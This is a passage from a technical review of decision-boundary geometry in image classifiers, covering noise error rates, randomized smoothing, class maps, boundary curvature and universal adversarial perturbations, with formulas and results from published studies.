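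Fawzi and colleagues tested the formula on networks of the time, using 1,000 images for each network and subspaces of between a quarter and a hundredth of the full dimension. The distances were on average no more than 10% above the prediction, and no more than 4% above it for VGG-19, a convolutional network for ImageNet. This suggests that the boundaries near these images curve very little, as the proof for deep networks assumes. The measurements do not include single random directions, but the paper gives one example, in which the noise that changed a network's prediction from cauliflower to artichoke was plainly visible. In another demonstration, the subspace was made up of combinations of shifted and rescaled copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016". One combination, too faint to see, made a network misclassify a photograph as a pineapple.

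### From an error rate to a distance

The same geometry can be used in reverse, to estimate the boundary distance from the number of errors that noise causes. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used Gaussian noise, which adds to every pixel value an independent random number from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The length of the noise is almost always close to $σ\sqrt{d}$. Its component towards a flat boundary, however, is a single bell-curve number with standard deviation σ, whatever the dimension. The image crosses the boundary when that component exceeds $r$. If this happens in a share μ of cases, then

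$$r = -σ\,Φ^{-1}(μ),$$

where $Φ^{-1}(μ)$ is the point on the standard bell curve with a share μ of the curve below it. For μ = 1%, it is −2.33.

Suppose a linear classifier for CIFAR-10 misclassifies 1% of noisy copies of an image at σ = 0.1. The nearest error is then 0.1 × 2.33, or about 0.23, from the image. A typical noisy copy is 0.1 × √3072, or about 5.54, from the image, which is more than 20 times as far. In three dimensions, a typical noisy copy would be only 0.17 away, so the nearest error would be farther from the image than most noisy copies.

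Ford and colleagues tested whether deep networks follow the formula, using several networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the σ that gave a 1% error rate and used projected gradient descent to search for the nearest error. Most results were close to the line for a flat boundary, and they concluded that adversarial examples are about as close to the original images as expected from the error rates in noise. However, each plotted point is a median over 50 images, which hides differences between individual images.

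Those differences can be large. For one CIFAR-10 image, Ford and colleagues give a predicted distance of 0.081, while a targeted search found an error at 0.159. (The error rate they state for that image, 0.21%, would give 0.115.) For an ImageNet photograph of a panda, noise with σ = 0.08 made the classifier predict *miniature poodle* 0.1% of the time. For that rate, the formula gives a distance of 0.246, and a targeted search reached the class at 0.189. But an untargeted search found the class *indri*, a kind of lemur, at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance.

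The prediction used only the *miniature poodle* errors, so it was not an estimate for *indri*. A flat boundary at 0.024 would put 38% of the noisy copies on the *indri* side, but Ford and colleagues do not give the actual share. If it was much lower, the *indri* region near this photograph must be thin or strongly curved, and errors on noisy copies would barely reveal it.

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a similar result without assuming anything about the boundary's shape. If a network misclassifies a share μ of the noisy copies, and μ is below one half, then at least half of the copies are within $-σ\,Φ^{-1}(μ)$ of an error. For a given error rate, the typical distance to an error is greatest when the boundary is flat. At σ = 0.6, which is very heavy noise, the error rate would have to be below $10^{-15}$ for the typical distance to exceed 5. The theorem applies to the noisy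 copies, and the original image may be farther from an error than they are.

### Training on noise

If the two kinds of sensitivity are related, reducing one should reduce the other. Ford and colleagues compared networks with standard training, training on images with Gaussian noise, and adversarial training. Noise training and adversarial training both increased the σ needed for a 1% error rate and the distance to the nearest error. Noise training increased σ more, while adversarial training increased the distance more. The adversarially trained network also departed most from the flat-boundary line, with errors farther away than the formula predicts.

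Networks trained on noisy images still misclassified many noisy test images. A CIFAR-10 network trained with noise of σ = 0.15 classified 99.9% of noisy training images correctly, but only 77.5% of noisy test images. Another network, trained and tested at σ = 0.25, classified 62.2% of test images correctly.

The adversarially trained MNIST network by Mądry and colleagues is an exception. It withstands small adversarial perturbations, but on images with Gaussian noise (σ = 0.3) its accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for a network with standard training. With random black pixels, the accuracies were 27.5% and 81.4%. According to Ford and colleagues, this network appears to have learned to apply a threshold to the pixel values, which removes small changes but makes the boundary far from flat.

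Ford and colleagues also tested several ImageNet defences whose apparent robustness came from obfuscated gradients. None improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, so the researchers recommend testing new defences in noise, which takes little compute. However, a defence can fail this check and still resist the perturbations it was trained on, as the MNIST network did.

### Passing thousands of random tests

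A network's prediction can also survive a very large number of random perturbations even when a nearby adversarial perturbation would change it. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) split CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST and a set of German traffic signs into pairs of classes and trained a small convolutional network on each pair. They also tested two ready-made ImageNet networks. For each image, they looked for the shortest perturbation along the gradient that changed the class, then tried 2,000 random perturbations up to 2, 5 or 10 times as long.

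| Images | Adversarial perturbation found | Noise, 2 times as long | Noise, 5 times as long | Noise, 10 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, pairs | 89.96% | 0.17% | 2.57% | 40.57% |
| Fashion-MNIST, pairs | 53.01% | 0.09% | 13.35% | 57.43% |
| Traffic signs, pairs | 77.00% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.07% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 94.2% | not tested | not tested | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG-19 | 97.07% | not tested | not tested | 1.4% |

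The noise columns show the share of vulnerable images for which at least one of the 2,000 perturbations changed the class. Most individual perturbations did not change the class, even when they were ten times as long. For a picture of a cat, 83 of the 2,000 changed the class from *cat*, although the noise had a length of 19.4, enough to push some pixel values well outside the valid range. For an aeroplane, only four changed the class.

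Sutton and colleagues explain this with a bound for flat boundaries. If the boundary is at distance $r$ and the experimenter picks a random point within a distance $R$ of the image, the probability of crossing the boundary is at most

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{r^2}{R^2}\right)^{d/2}.$$

This probability shrinks exponentially as the dimension grows. For a CIFAR-10 image, it is about 3 × 10⁻²⁸ when $R$ is five times $r$, and about one in ten million when $R$ is ten times $r$. At ten times the length, 2,000 attempts should therefore almost never succeed, but they succeeded on about 40% of the vulnerable images.

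The likely reason is that the boundary was closer than the search found. Sutton and colleagues searched in only one direction per image, so the lengths they report are upper bounds on the distance to the boundary. The formula by Ford and colleagues gives a second estimate of that distance. For the cat, with 83 errors in 2,000 at a noise length of 19.4, the formula gives about 0.6, while the search found a perturbation of length 1.94. For the aeroplane, the formula gives 0.2 and the search 0.39. Curved boundaries could also explain part of the difference. Either way, the errors under noise did give information about the boundary distance, but only at noise lengths far greater than that distance.

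Sutton and colleagues are more pessimistic than Ford and colleagues about training on noise. They found that it hardly reduced the share of images with an adversarial perturbation, and that strong noise lowered accuracy. On the airplane and car pair, for example, test accuracy fell from 96.45% to 89.5% when the noise could change every value by up to 0.5. But they counted any successful perturbation up to a length of 5, ten times the usual L2 limit for CIFAR-10, so a moderate increase in the length needed to change the prediction would hardly affect that share.

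The perturbations they measured did not consistently get longer either. With noise of up to 0.1 per value, the average length of successful perturbations fell for all nine pairs of classes they report. With noise of up to 0.5, it rose for five pairs and fell for four. These averages exclude images that the network misclassified or whose predicted class the search could not change, so they are an imperfect measure of boundary distance. The disagreement may also come from the search method, since projected gradient descent can follow a bent path, while Sutton and colleagues searched along a single straight line.

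### Noise that restores the original class

Noise can change the predicted class of an adversarial image back to the original one. In *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020) added increasing amounts of Gaussian noise to an adversarial version of an ImageNet photograph and recorded 100 predictions at each level. At first, the network predicted the adversarial class. With more noise it returned to the original class, and with still more it predicted a third class. The range of noise levels that restored the original class was widest when the adversarial perturbation was very small. It narrowed as the perturbation grew and eventually disappeared.

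Adding random noise to an adversarial image often restores the correct class if the search for the perturbation did not take the noise into account. In tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, adversarial perturbations reduced accuracy to zero, and suitable noise raised it to about 85% and 70% respectively, compared with 93.56% and 76.13% on unchanged images. Rounding the colours or compressing the image worked about as well as noise, and the size of the change mattered more than its type. But Dziedzic and Krishnan reduced accuracy to zero again with a search that included the noise and ran for enough steps.

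For most noisy copies of an adversarial image to recover the original class in this way, that class's region must curve around the adversarial one. If the boundary were flat, more than half of the noisy copies of an adversarial image just beyond it would be on the adversarial side, however strong the noise.

In *Persistent Classification*, Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2024) measured how well an image's predicted class withstands noise by its persistence, the largest noise level σ up to which at least 70% of noisy copies keep that class. If the boundary between classes is flat, persistence is about 1.9 times the image's distance from it, so two images equally far from the boundary on opposite sides have the same persistence.

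Adversarial images were much less persistent than the original images. For photographs of goldfinches, the originals had about 3 times the persistence of the adversarial images on AlexNet and 13 times on VGG-16. Along a straight line from a goldfinch to an adversarial image that VGG-16 classified as an indigo bunting, another bird, persistence dropped sharply at the decision boundary. When Bell and colleagues added noise to such an adversarial image, *goldfinch* became the most common prediction for a short range of σ before other classes replaced it. For some other adversarial images, the original class never became the most common prediction.

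Adversarial images do not always have low persistence. On MNIST, changing the simplest networks' predictions took such large perturbations that the adversarial images were more persistent than ordinary digits (1.68 versus 0.93 in one case). For larger convolutional networks, adversarial images were less persistent, at about 0.09 versus 0.8 for ordinary ones. In *Deep Learning Models Are Vulnerable, But Adversarial Examples Are Even More Vulnerable*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that adversarial images from CIFAR-10 were similarly unstable when small parts of the image were covered instead of noise being added.

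### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing uses noise to build a new classifier with a guaranteed minimum boundary distance. It makes many noisy copies of an image, runs the original network on each, and returns the class with the most votes. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proves that this voting classifier keeps its predicted class under every perturbation with an L2 length below

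$$R = \frac{σ}{2}\left(Φ^{-1}(p_A) - Φ^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where $p_A$ is the vote share of the winning class and $p_B$ is that of the runner-up.

For example, if σ = 0.25 and the vote shares are 0.99 and 0.01, the two values of $Φ^{-1}$ are 2.33 and −2.33, so the radius is 0.125 × 4.65, or about 0.58. On CIFAR-10, the noise has a typical length of about 13.9, so the guarantee covers a much smaller change than the noise used to obtain it. In the L-infinity norm, the radius covers changes of up to about 2.7/255 per value, a third of the usual limit of 8/255.

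The guarantee works because moving the image also moves the cloud of noisy copies. After a short move, the new cloud mostly overlaps the old one, so the vote shares can change only gradually. They change fastest if a flat boundary separates the two classes and the image moves straight towards it. In the example, the share of the winning class then falls from 0.99 to 0.5 over a distance of 0.58. The formula by Ford and colleagues gives the same distance for a 1% error rate at σ = 0.25. For any other shape of boundary, the winning class keeps its majority over at least this distance. No larger radius can be guaranteed from the vote shares alone.

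The guarantee covers only the voting classifier, so a single run of the original network on the perturbed image, without the noise and the vote, is not covered. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) notes that the original network can be any classifier. That network may misclassify an image changed by a distance of 0.024, as with the panda, while the vote around the same image stays the same up to 0.58. A thin region of errors next to the image contains few of the noisy copies, so it has little effect on the vote.

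Randomized smoothing does not need to find the original network's errors, because its guarantee depends only on the vote shares. One of the objections by Sutton and colleagues therefore doesn't apply to the theorem. They argue that certifying robustness with random noise needs an exponentially large number of samples, because noise so rarely produces an adversarial perturbation. That is a problem for a test that tries to find the network's errors.

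*LipNeXt* (2026) reports that estimating those vote shares takes thousands to tens of thousands of network runs per image. Because the shares are estimates, the method also has a small chance, usually below 0.1%, of guaranteeing too large a radius. Adding samples increases the radius only slowly. At σ = 0.25 and a 0.1% risk of error, 1,000 unanimous votes support a radius of about 0.62, and 10,000 support about 0.80. A larger σ increases the radius for the same vote shares, but those shares usually fall because the network has to recognise noisier images.

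## The classes that surround an image

A class map shows which classes lie around an image and how their regions are arranged, but only on a flat slice through the input space. The boundary distance and the error rate in noise each sum up the image's surroundings in one number, so they don't show this layout.

### Drawing a class map

David Warde-Farley and Ian Goodfellow drew such maps in a 2016 chapter of *Perturbations, Optimization, and Statistics* (Hazan, Papandreou and Tarlow, 2023 edition). Researchers call them church window plots because the patches of colour look like stained glass. Mapping the surroundings of a CIFAR-10 image $x$ takes four steps:

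1. Choose a horizontal direction, usually an adversarial perturbation of the image, and divide it by its length to get $u$.
2. Choose a second direction $w$, which can be adversarial or random. Subtract the part of it that lies along $u$, leaving $w - (u^\top w)\,u$, and divide by the length to get $v$. The two axes are now perpendicular and have length 1, so distances on the map are L2 distances in the input space.
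3. Run the network on $x + au + bv$ for every point $(a, b)$ of a grid, and colour the point by its predicted class. White traditionally stands for the correct class. A grid of 200 by 200 points takes 40,000 predictions.
4. Mark the limits of valid pixel values. Each value must satisfy $0 \le x_i + a u_i + b v_i \le 1$, which usually allows only a strip of the map. The valid area is where all 3,072 strips overlap, and it is always a convex polygon.

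A limit on the L2 norm appears on the map as a circle around the image, and a limit on the L-infinity norm appears as a polygon. On one of the maps by Ford and colleagues, the polygon looks like a small diamond.

Not all published maps use this common scale. In *DeepAdversaries*, Ćiprijanović, Kafkes and colleagues (2021) mapped a network that sorts galaxies into spirals, ellipticals and mergers. Their axes refer to the 256 numbers that the network computes just before its last layers, rather than to pixel values, so a point on such a map may not correspond to any image. They also rescale each axis to run from −1 to 1, and warn that distances on different maps are therefore not comparable.

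### What a slice leaves out

A map shows two of the 3,072 dimensions, and its appearance depends heavily on which two. Ford and colleagues drew several maps around the same CIFAR-10 image. Projected gradient descent had found an error 0.12 away, so a map through that error has a boundary very close to the image. But on a map through two errors found with random noise, the boundary does not appear close. With two random axes, a flat boundary at 0.12 would typically appear about 4.7 away, or $\sqrt{3072/2}$ times as far.

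A map can leave out the region nearest the image. Ford and colleagues' map of the panda photograph shows the *miniature poodle* error but not the *indri* error, which is much closer to the photograph.

Errors that look unrelated can also share a direction. For the CIFAR-10 image, a typical noise perturbation was about 2.8 long. Ford and colleagues averaged many of the noisy copies that the network misclassified. The average was only 0.33 from the original image, but the network still misclassified it. Most of the noise had cancelled out, leaving a component that pointed across the boundary.

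A map can't show that a region is isolated either, because two patches of the same colour may join up outside the slice. Drawing several maps of one image gives a better idea of its surroundings. *Controlling Over-generalization and its Effect on Adversarial Examples Generation and Detection* (2018) uses four maps for each adversarial direction, each with a different random axis perpendicular to that direction. In the lecture *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training*, Goodfellow (2016) contrasts maps along adversarial directions with maps along random ones, and comments, "Adversarial examples are not noise".

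### Fifty perpendicular directions

Paiton and colleagues measured the boundary in up to 50 dimensions at once. They studied a ResNet-50 and a larger convolutional network, WideResNet-70-16, each in one version with standard training and one with adversarial training. They used 100 CIFAR-10 images, ten from each class, that all four networks classified correctly.

For each image, they first searched for the shortest perturbation $δ_1$ that changes the predicted class. They then looked for the shortest one perpendicular to $δ_1$, the shortest one perpendicular to both of those, and so on. The search for the $m$-th perturbation solves

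$$\min_{δ_m} \; \frac{1}{L(x + δ_m)} + κ\,\|δ_m\|_2$$

under three conditions: the network misclassifies $x + δ_m$, all pixel values stay between 0 and 1, and $δ_k^\top δ_m = 0$ for every earlier $δ_k$. $L$ is the cross-entropy for the true class, so the first term is small when the network gives that class a low probability. The constant $κ$ sets how much the length counts, and a binary search chooses it. The search stopped after 50 directions per image because of the computing cost.

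The accuracies that Paiton and colleagues report for the ResNet-50 at different perturbation lengths give the share of the 100 images with a boundary within each length:

| L2 length | Standard, 1st direction | Standard, 10th direction | Adversarial, 1st direction | Adversarial, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46% | 12% | 5% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 89% | 12% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 28% | 4% |
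| 1 | 100% | 100% | 60% | 19% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 97% | 81% |

With standard training, every image had a boundary within a distance of 0.5 in ten perpendicular directions. With adversarial training, the boundary was several times farther away. The two architectures gave similar results when the training method was the same, although with adversarial training the distances were somewhat larger for the WideResNet than for the ResNet-50.

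To measure the distance to the boundary in directions between the axes that the search found, Paiton and colleagues tried 100 random directions in each subspace, from the first few dimensions up to all 50. The distance grew smoothly and more slowly than the number of dimensions, and most of the growth occurred in the first few. In some cross-sections, the boundary was much farther away between two axes than along either of them, but this was less common.

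This is evidence against adversarial images being isolated points, an idea that Paiton and colleagues trace to the 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues. If the images were isolated, a direction between two adversarial directions would usually miss both images, and the distance would jump instead of growing smoothly.

A large adversarial subspace can also exist even though random noise rarely causes errors. Fifty dimensions are only 1.6% of the 3,072 input dimensions, so the projection of a random perturbation onto a 50-dimensional subspace typically has about 13% of the perturbation's length.

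The measured distances are less certain than the overall pattern. The search takes the shortest perturbation it finds at each stage and never revises earlier choices, so all the lengths are upper bounds. The averages between the axes may instead be too low because they exclude directions that left the valid pixel range, and the true growth may be steeper than the curves show.

The problem was worse on MNIST, where most pixel values are already close to 0 or 1. For the network with standard training, about 90% of the boundary points in the six-dimensional subspaces were outside the valid range. The search found fewer than 30 directions for more than 95% of the images. The evidence for large, continuous subspaces therefore comes mainly from CIFAR-10.

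### How the boundary curves

Finding 50 such directions suggests that the boundary bends. A linear classifier with ten classes would not normally have that many, because its predicted class depends on only nine differences between logits. Without limits on pixel values, a perfect search would run out of useful directions after nine steps.

The curvature of a circle is one divided by its radius, and that of a straight line is zero. A surface can curve by different amounts in different directions, so mathematicians describe it at each point by its principal curvatures, one for each of a set of perpendicular directions along the surface. The boundary of a CIFAR-10 network has 3,071 principal curvatures at each point, and the mean curvature is their average. Paiton and colleagues count curvature as positive where the boundary bends towards the image and negative where it bends away.

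Suppose an image is 0.1 from the boundary, and the boundary bends towards it with a curvature of 0.8, like a circle of radius 1.25. A straight path from the image, perpendicular to the shortest route to the boundary, then reaches the boundary after a distance of about 0.5. If the boundary were flat, the path would never reach it. The curvature at the nearest boundary point cannot be more than 10, because a tighter bend towards the image would bring another part of the boundary closer than 0.1.

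Paiton and colleagues measured the decision boundary's curvature for 50 images and ten directions per image. They replaced ReLU with a smooth function, since the boundary of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces joined at sharp edges. Every boundary point they tested had both positive and negative principal curvatures. The boundary curved more between an image and its adversarial version than between two test images. With standard training, its mean curvature near an image tended to be negative. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter in both places, especially near the images.

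Curvature was also much larger within the adversarial subspaces than within random ones. Noise lies mostly in directions where the boundary hardly bends, which helps explain why assuming a flat boundary predicts errors under noise fairly well. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) finds that the strongly curved directions also largely determine a network's decisions in ordinary classification, and argues that networks should therefore be vulnerable along them.

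Some earlier curvature measurements may be unreliable. Paiton and colleagues tested two published formulas on a ten-dimensional sphere of radius 1, where every principal curvature is 1. One formula was off by 150 on average and the other by 0.1, while their own was correct to within rounding. One extra zero among ten values would produce an error of 0.1, and its effect would hardly matter in 3,072 dimensions. The error of 150 is more serious, though Paiton and colleagues accept that the earlier studies may have computed the right values for their own cases.

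In *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume*, Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026) estimate how much boundary there is in a region, rather than its curvature at single points. They pick random points and use the fast gradient sign method to test whether each is within a small distance of the boundary. The share of points that are this close is roughly proportional to the boundary's area. For convolutional networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, a smaller boundary area was associated with higher accuracy. The relationship was less stable for fully connected networks, which do not reuse a small grid of weights across the image. The method's single-step search misses boundaries where the gradient is close to zero, which Burfitt and colleagues observed more often in networks trained long past their best test result.

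### Which classes lie nearby

Each of the 50 perturbations leads to a wrong class, so together they are a sample of the classes around the image. Paiton and colleagues measured how mixed these classes are by their entropy,

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the share that belongs to class $k$. The entropy is zero if all the perturbations lead to the same class, and highest if they are spread evenly over the nine other classes.

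| True class | ResNet-50, standard | ResNet-50, adversarial | WideResNet, standard | WideResNet, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| airplane | 1.70 | 1.81 | 1.83 | 1.84 |
| car | 1.01 | 1.26 | 1.47 | 1.44 |
| bird | 1.72 | 1.59 | 1.69 | 1.63 |
| cat | 1.56 | 1.97 | 1.53 | 1.41 |
| deer | 1.41 | 1.98 | 1.55 | 1.80 |
| dog | 1.51 | 1.82 | 1.49 | 1.61 |
| frog | 1.12 | 1.51 | 1.23 | 1.38 |
| horse | 1.63 | 1.78 | 1.65 | 1.95 |
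| ship | 1.74 | 1.39 | 1.78 | 1.77 |
| truck | 1.79 | 1.88 | 1.68 | 1.79 |

For the ResNet-50, adversarial training increased the entropy for eight of the ten classes, and the average rose from 1.52 to 1.70. For the WideResNet, it increased the entropy for only six, and the average rose from 1.59 to 1.66. The changes for individual classes differed between the architectures. The entropy for *cat* rose by 0.41 in one network and fell by 0.12 in the other, while the entropy for *ship* fell sharply in one and hardly at all in the other. With ten images per class and one training run per network, some of these differences may be due to chance.

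Paiton and colleagues conclude that after adversarial training, the classes near an image are more varied and match the image's meaning less closely. The entropies support the first claim, at least on average, but can't establish the second. A cat image whose neighbours are half dogs and half deer has the same entropy as one whose neighbours are half dogs and half trucks. Testing the second claim would require measuring how similar each neighbouring class is to the true one.

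Adversarial training made the perturbations more meaningful. When the adversarially trained network misclassified ships as cars, for example, the perturbed images had shapes like wheels. One ship image, after a perturbation of length 1.12, could pass for a car at first glance. But a horse image perturbed by 1.2 in another direction still clearly showed a horse, so length alone doesn't determine whether a person would see a different class.

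The ImageNet transfer experiment by Ozbulak and colleagues gives more direct evidence about similarity. About 60% of the misclassified images moved to one of the three classes that had scored highest for the original photograph. The researchers question whether confusing two similar brown dog breeds should count as much as misreading a road sign. Classes can also be neighbours only because they look alike. *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"* (2020) found that DeepFool generally caused the least semantic confusion of the attacks it compared, but sometimes moved an image to an unrelated class with similar visual patterns.

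The mix of neighbouring classes may differ in random directions. In *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, He, Li and Song (2018) followed 1,000 random perpendicular directions from each CIFAR-10 image and recorded the first new class in each. Around adversarial images, most directions tended to lead to a single class. For adversarial images just across the boundary, this was usually the original class, which fits the finding that noise can restore it. Ordinary images had a wider mix of neighbouring classes, though the difference was smaller on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST.

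Paiton and colleagues object that He and colleagues clipped pixel values in the MNIST experiment, which changes the search directions. In a check on 100 MNIST images, no two of the clipped directions were still exactly perpendicular. The search therefore did not cover the input space evenly, but this alone does not explain why adversarial and ordinary images had different neighbours.

### Chosen labels and drawn shapes

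The experiments so far recorded whichever classes were nearby. Fort (2023), in *Multi-attacks*, chose the classes in advance and searched for perturbations that produced them. The network was a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and the images were enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures. A single perturbation, added to every image in a batch, had to move each image to its own randomly chosen class. The search lowered the average cross-entropy for the chosen classes and did not limit the perturbation's magnitude. After 200 steps, it had succeeded on every image in batches of up to about 160. The perturbations were large compared with the usual limit of 8/255.

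Fort also chose which classes appeared along a straight line. Adding the same perturbation to a picture of an airplane one to five times gave five different classes, all selected beforehand. Another perturbation changed the predicted class of a picture of a bird to *nematode*, a kind of worm, at every whole multiple from 1 to 60, and the class stayed the same up to a multiple of about 160.

In one experiment, Fort optimised both axes of a class map, assigning a class to each of 288 grid points around a picture of a biplane. In the resulting map, the points in the class *turtle* form the shape of a tortoise and those in the class *laptop* spell "AGI", on a background of *daisy*.

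Fort uses the batches to estimate how many separate regions surround an image. If each region's class is chosen at random from $C$ classes, the chance that one perturbation gives the right class for all $n$ images is $(1/C)^n$. A successful perturbation should then exist only if there are about $N = C^n$ regions. With 1,000 classes and 100 images, that is $10^{300}$ regions.

But a search that follows the gradient does not try regions at random, and a much simpler network would also allow such perturbations. If the logits were exactly linear around each image, with different gradients for different images, there would be at most 1,000 regions around an image. Each image in the batch would add 999 linear conditions, and the 150,528 values of the perturbation could generally satisfy them for about 150 images at once if its size were unlimited. The batches therefore show that a search in so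 many dimensions can meet many conditions at once, but they are weak evidence for the number of regions.

A classifier with linear logits could also produce the straight lines, but not the drawings. It divides any slice into convex areas, with at most one for each class, while letters and the outline of a tortoise require boundaries that bend or classes with more than one area. The drawings also show that an experimenter who optimises the axes can make a map look almost any way they want, so the shapes in such a map are weak evidence of what a typical slice looks like.

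The training data still affect how easily a search can produce chosen labels. Fort trained one network on CIFAR-10 with the correct labels and another with the labels randomly shuffled. At a given perturbation size, more images changed to their chosen classes on the network trained with shuffled labels. The number of successful changes fell as Fort averaged the logits of more independently trained networks.

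## Fixed patterns that change the class of most images

A universal perturbation is one fixed pattern that changes the predicted class of most images, including images not used to find it. Most of the searches described so far compute a new perturbation for every image, whereas a universal perturbation is computed once and then added to each new image.

### Building a universal perturbation

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a pattern $v$ that meets two conditions:

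$$\|v\|_p \le ξ \quad \text{and} \quad P\big(\hat{k}(x + v) \neq \hat{k}(x)\big) \ge q.$$

The first limits the magnitude of the pattern to ξ, and the second requires a flip rate of at least $q$ over natural images. The search starts with $v = 0$ and goes through a set of training images one at a time:

1. Add the current $v$ to the image. If the predicted class changes, go on to the next image.
2. If it doesn't, use DeepFool to find the shortest extra perturbation that takes $x + v$ across a decision boundary.
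3. Add this extra perturbation to $v$. If $v$ now exceeds the limit, project it back, as in projected gradient descent.

A step that changes the class of one image can undo the change for an earlier one, so the search usually makes several passes. It stops once the flip rate on the training images reaches $q$. The resulting pattern is within the limit but is not necessarily the shortest one.

The experiments used 10,000 ImageNet photographs to build each pattern and 50,000 others to test it. The limits on pattern size were an L2 norm of 7.8, about 4% of the norm of an average photograph, and an L-infinity norm of 10/255. Patterns this small are barely visible.

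| Network | Flip rate, L2 limit of 7.8 | Flip rate, L-infinity limit of 10/255 |
|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 85.6% | 93.3% |
| VGG-F | 87.0% | 93.7% |
| VGG-16 | 90.3% | 78.3% |
| VGG-19 | 84.5% | 77.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 82.0% | 78.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 88.5% | 84.0% |

The patterns change the predicted class almost as often for new images as they do for the photographs used in the search, with rates within 2.5 percentage points of each other. Even a search over 500 photographs, fewer than the number of classes, gave a pattern that changed the class GoogLeNet predicted for more than 30% of new images.

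Later searches need less data. *FG-UAP* (Ye, Cheng and Huang, 2022) looks at the list of numbers that a network computes just before its last layer. It uses gradients to adjust the pattern until adding it to an image makes this list as dissimilar as possible from the original image's list. Patterns made from only 32 photographs, with a limit of 10/255, changed the predicted class of 88% to 97% of ImageNet test images on six convolutional networks.

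### Why one pattern works on many images

A universal perturbation with an L2 length of 7.8 changed the predicted class of 85% of the test images on CaffeNet, while random patterns of the same length changed 10%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimate that random noise would need a length of about 78 to change the class of most images. From that estimate, the square-root formula for flat boundaries gives a distance of about 0.2 between a typical image and its nearest boundary. The universal perturbation is thus about 40 times as long as a perturbation made for one image, but a tenth as long as the random noise needed for the same effect.

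A fixed pattern would do little better than noise if the boundaries near different images faced in unrelated directions. To test this, the researchers collected the direction of the shortest perturbation for many images and found that most of these directions lie close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the input space. A random pattern of length 7.8 from the 100 most important dimensions changed the predicted class of 38% of new images, compared with 10% for ordinary noise. The universal perturbation changed more than twice as many as the random pattern.

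Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues attribute much of the remaining difference to the curvature of the decision boundaries in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (2017). They first prove a result for flat boundaries. If the shortest perturbations that change each image's class have length $r$ and lie in an $m$-dimensional subspace, then adding or subtracting one fixed vector of length around $\sqrt{m}\,r$ changes the class of most images. For a linear classifier with 1,000 classes, $m = 999$, so this length is about $32r$, compared with $388r$ for noise on ImageNet. In deep networks $m$ is usually larger than the number of classes, so the bound is too loose to explain why universal perturbations are so small.

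They then prove that much shorter patterns exist if the boundaries near most images bend towards the image along the same directions. For most images, a step along such a direction reaches the boundary after a shorter distance. To check the assumption, they measured the boundary's curvature near 100 CIFAR-10 training images on LeNet, a small convolutional network, and picked out the directions with the strongest average bend towards the image. Random patterns from the subspace spanned by these directions changed the class of nearly 85% of unseen images, and were a fifth as long as noise would need to be. The 2016 algorithm needed at least 2,000 images to do as well.

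The negative mean curvature that Paiton and colleagues measured is compatible with this result, because the decision boundary can bend strongly towards the image along a few shared directions without changing the average much.

A shared subspace also explains why training against universal perturbations helped little. Running the 2016 search with the training images in different orders gave nearly perpendicular patterns, with cosine similarities of at most 0.1. The researchers trained VGG-F for five more passes over its training images, adding one of ten universal perturbations to about half of them. A new search against the retrained network found a pattern with a flip rate of 76.2%, down from 93.7%. After a second round of training, the rate was 80.0%.

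### Transfer between networks

Patterns computed on one network often change the predicted class of images on another. In the 2016 experiments, a pattern for VGG-19 flipped 53.6% to 73.5% of images on the other five networks, and a pattern for ResNet-152 flipped 45.5% to 50.5%. Patterns from newer methods transfer better. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (2025) computes a pattern on AlexNet that flips 97.2% of images on that network and 38.9% to 68.2% on four other convolutional networks. In the same comparison, the 2016 method reached 84.3% on AlexNet and 22.1% to 39.2% on the others.

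Ye and colleagues also tested three transformers from a family called DeiT, with the following flip rates:

| Pattern computed on | Same network | Other convolutional networks | Other transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks | 91.5–98.4% | 39.5–95.5% | 12.7–32.3% |
| Transformers | 83.5–92.5% | 22.5–56.7% | 20.5–36.8% |

Universal perturbations made for transformers are only slightly less effective than those made for convolutional networks. But few patterns made for other models work on a transformer, even when the other model is a transformer from the same family. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) addresses this problem for CLIP, a model that matches images with text, by seeking a single pattern that works across images, models, types of data and tasks.

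### Dominant classes

A universal perturbation moves most images into a few classes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew an arrow from each ImageNet class to the class that most of its images moved to on GoogLeNet. The arrows formed separate clusters, and most arrows in each cluster pointed to a single class. The search for the perturbation does not favour these dominant classes. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021) notes that untargeted universal perturbations generally push most images towards the same class.

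The 2016 paper suggests that dominant classes have large decision regions. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* instead explains them by how logits respond to single directions. For a chosen class, the experiment uses DeepFool to move images of other classes to the edge of that class's region, and averages the boundary's curvature there over all of them. It then ranks directions in the input space by this average curvature, from most positive, through flat, to most negative. Finally, it adds increasing amounts of one direction to many images and records the logit of the chosen class.

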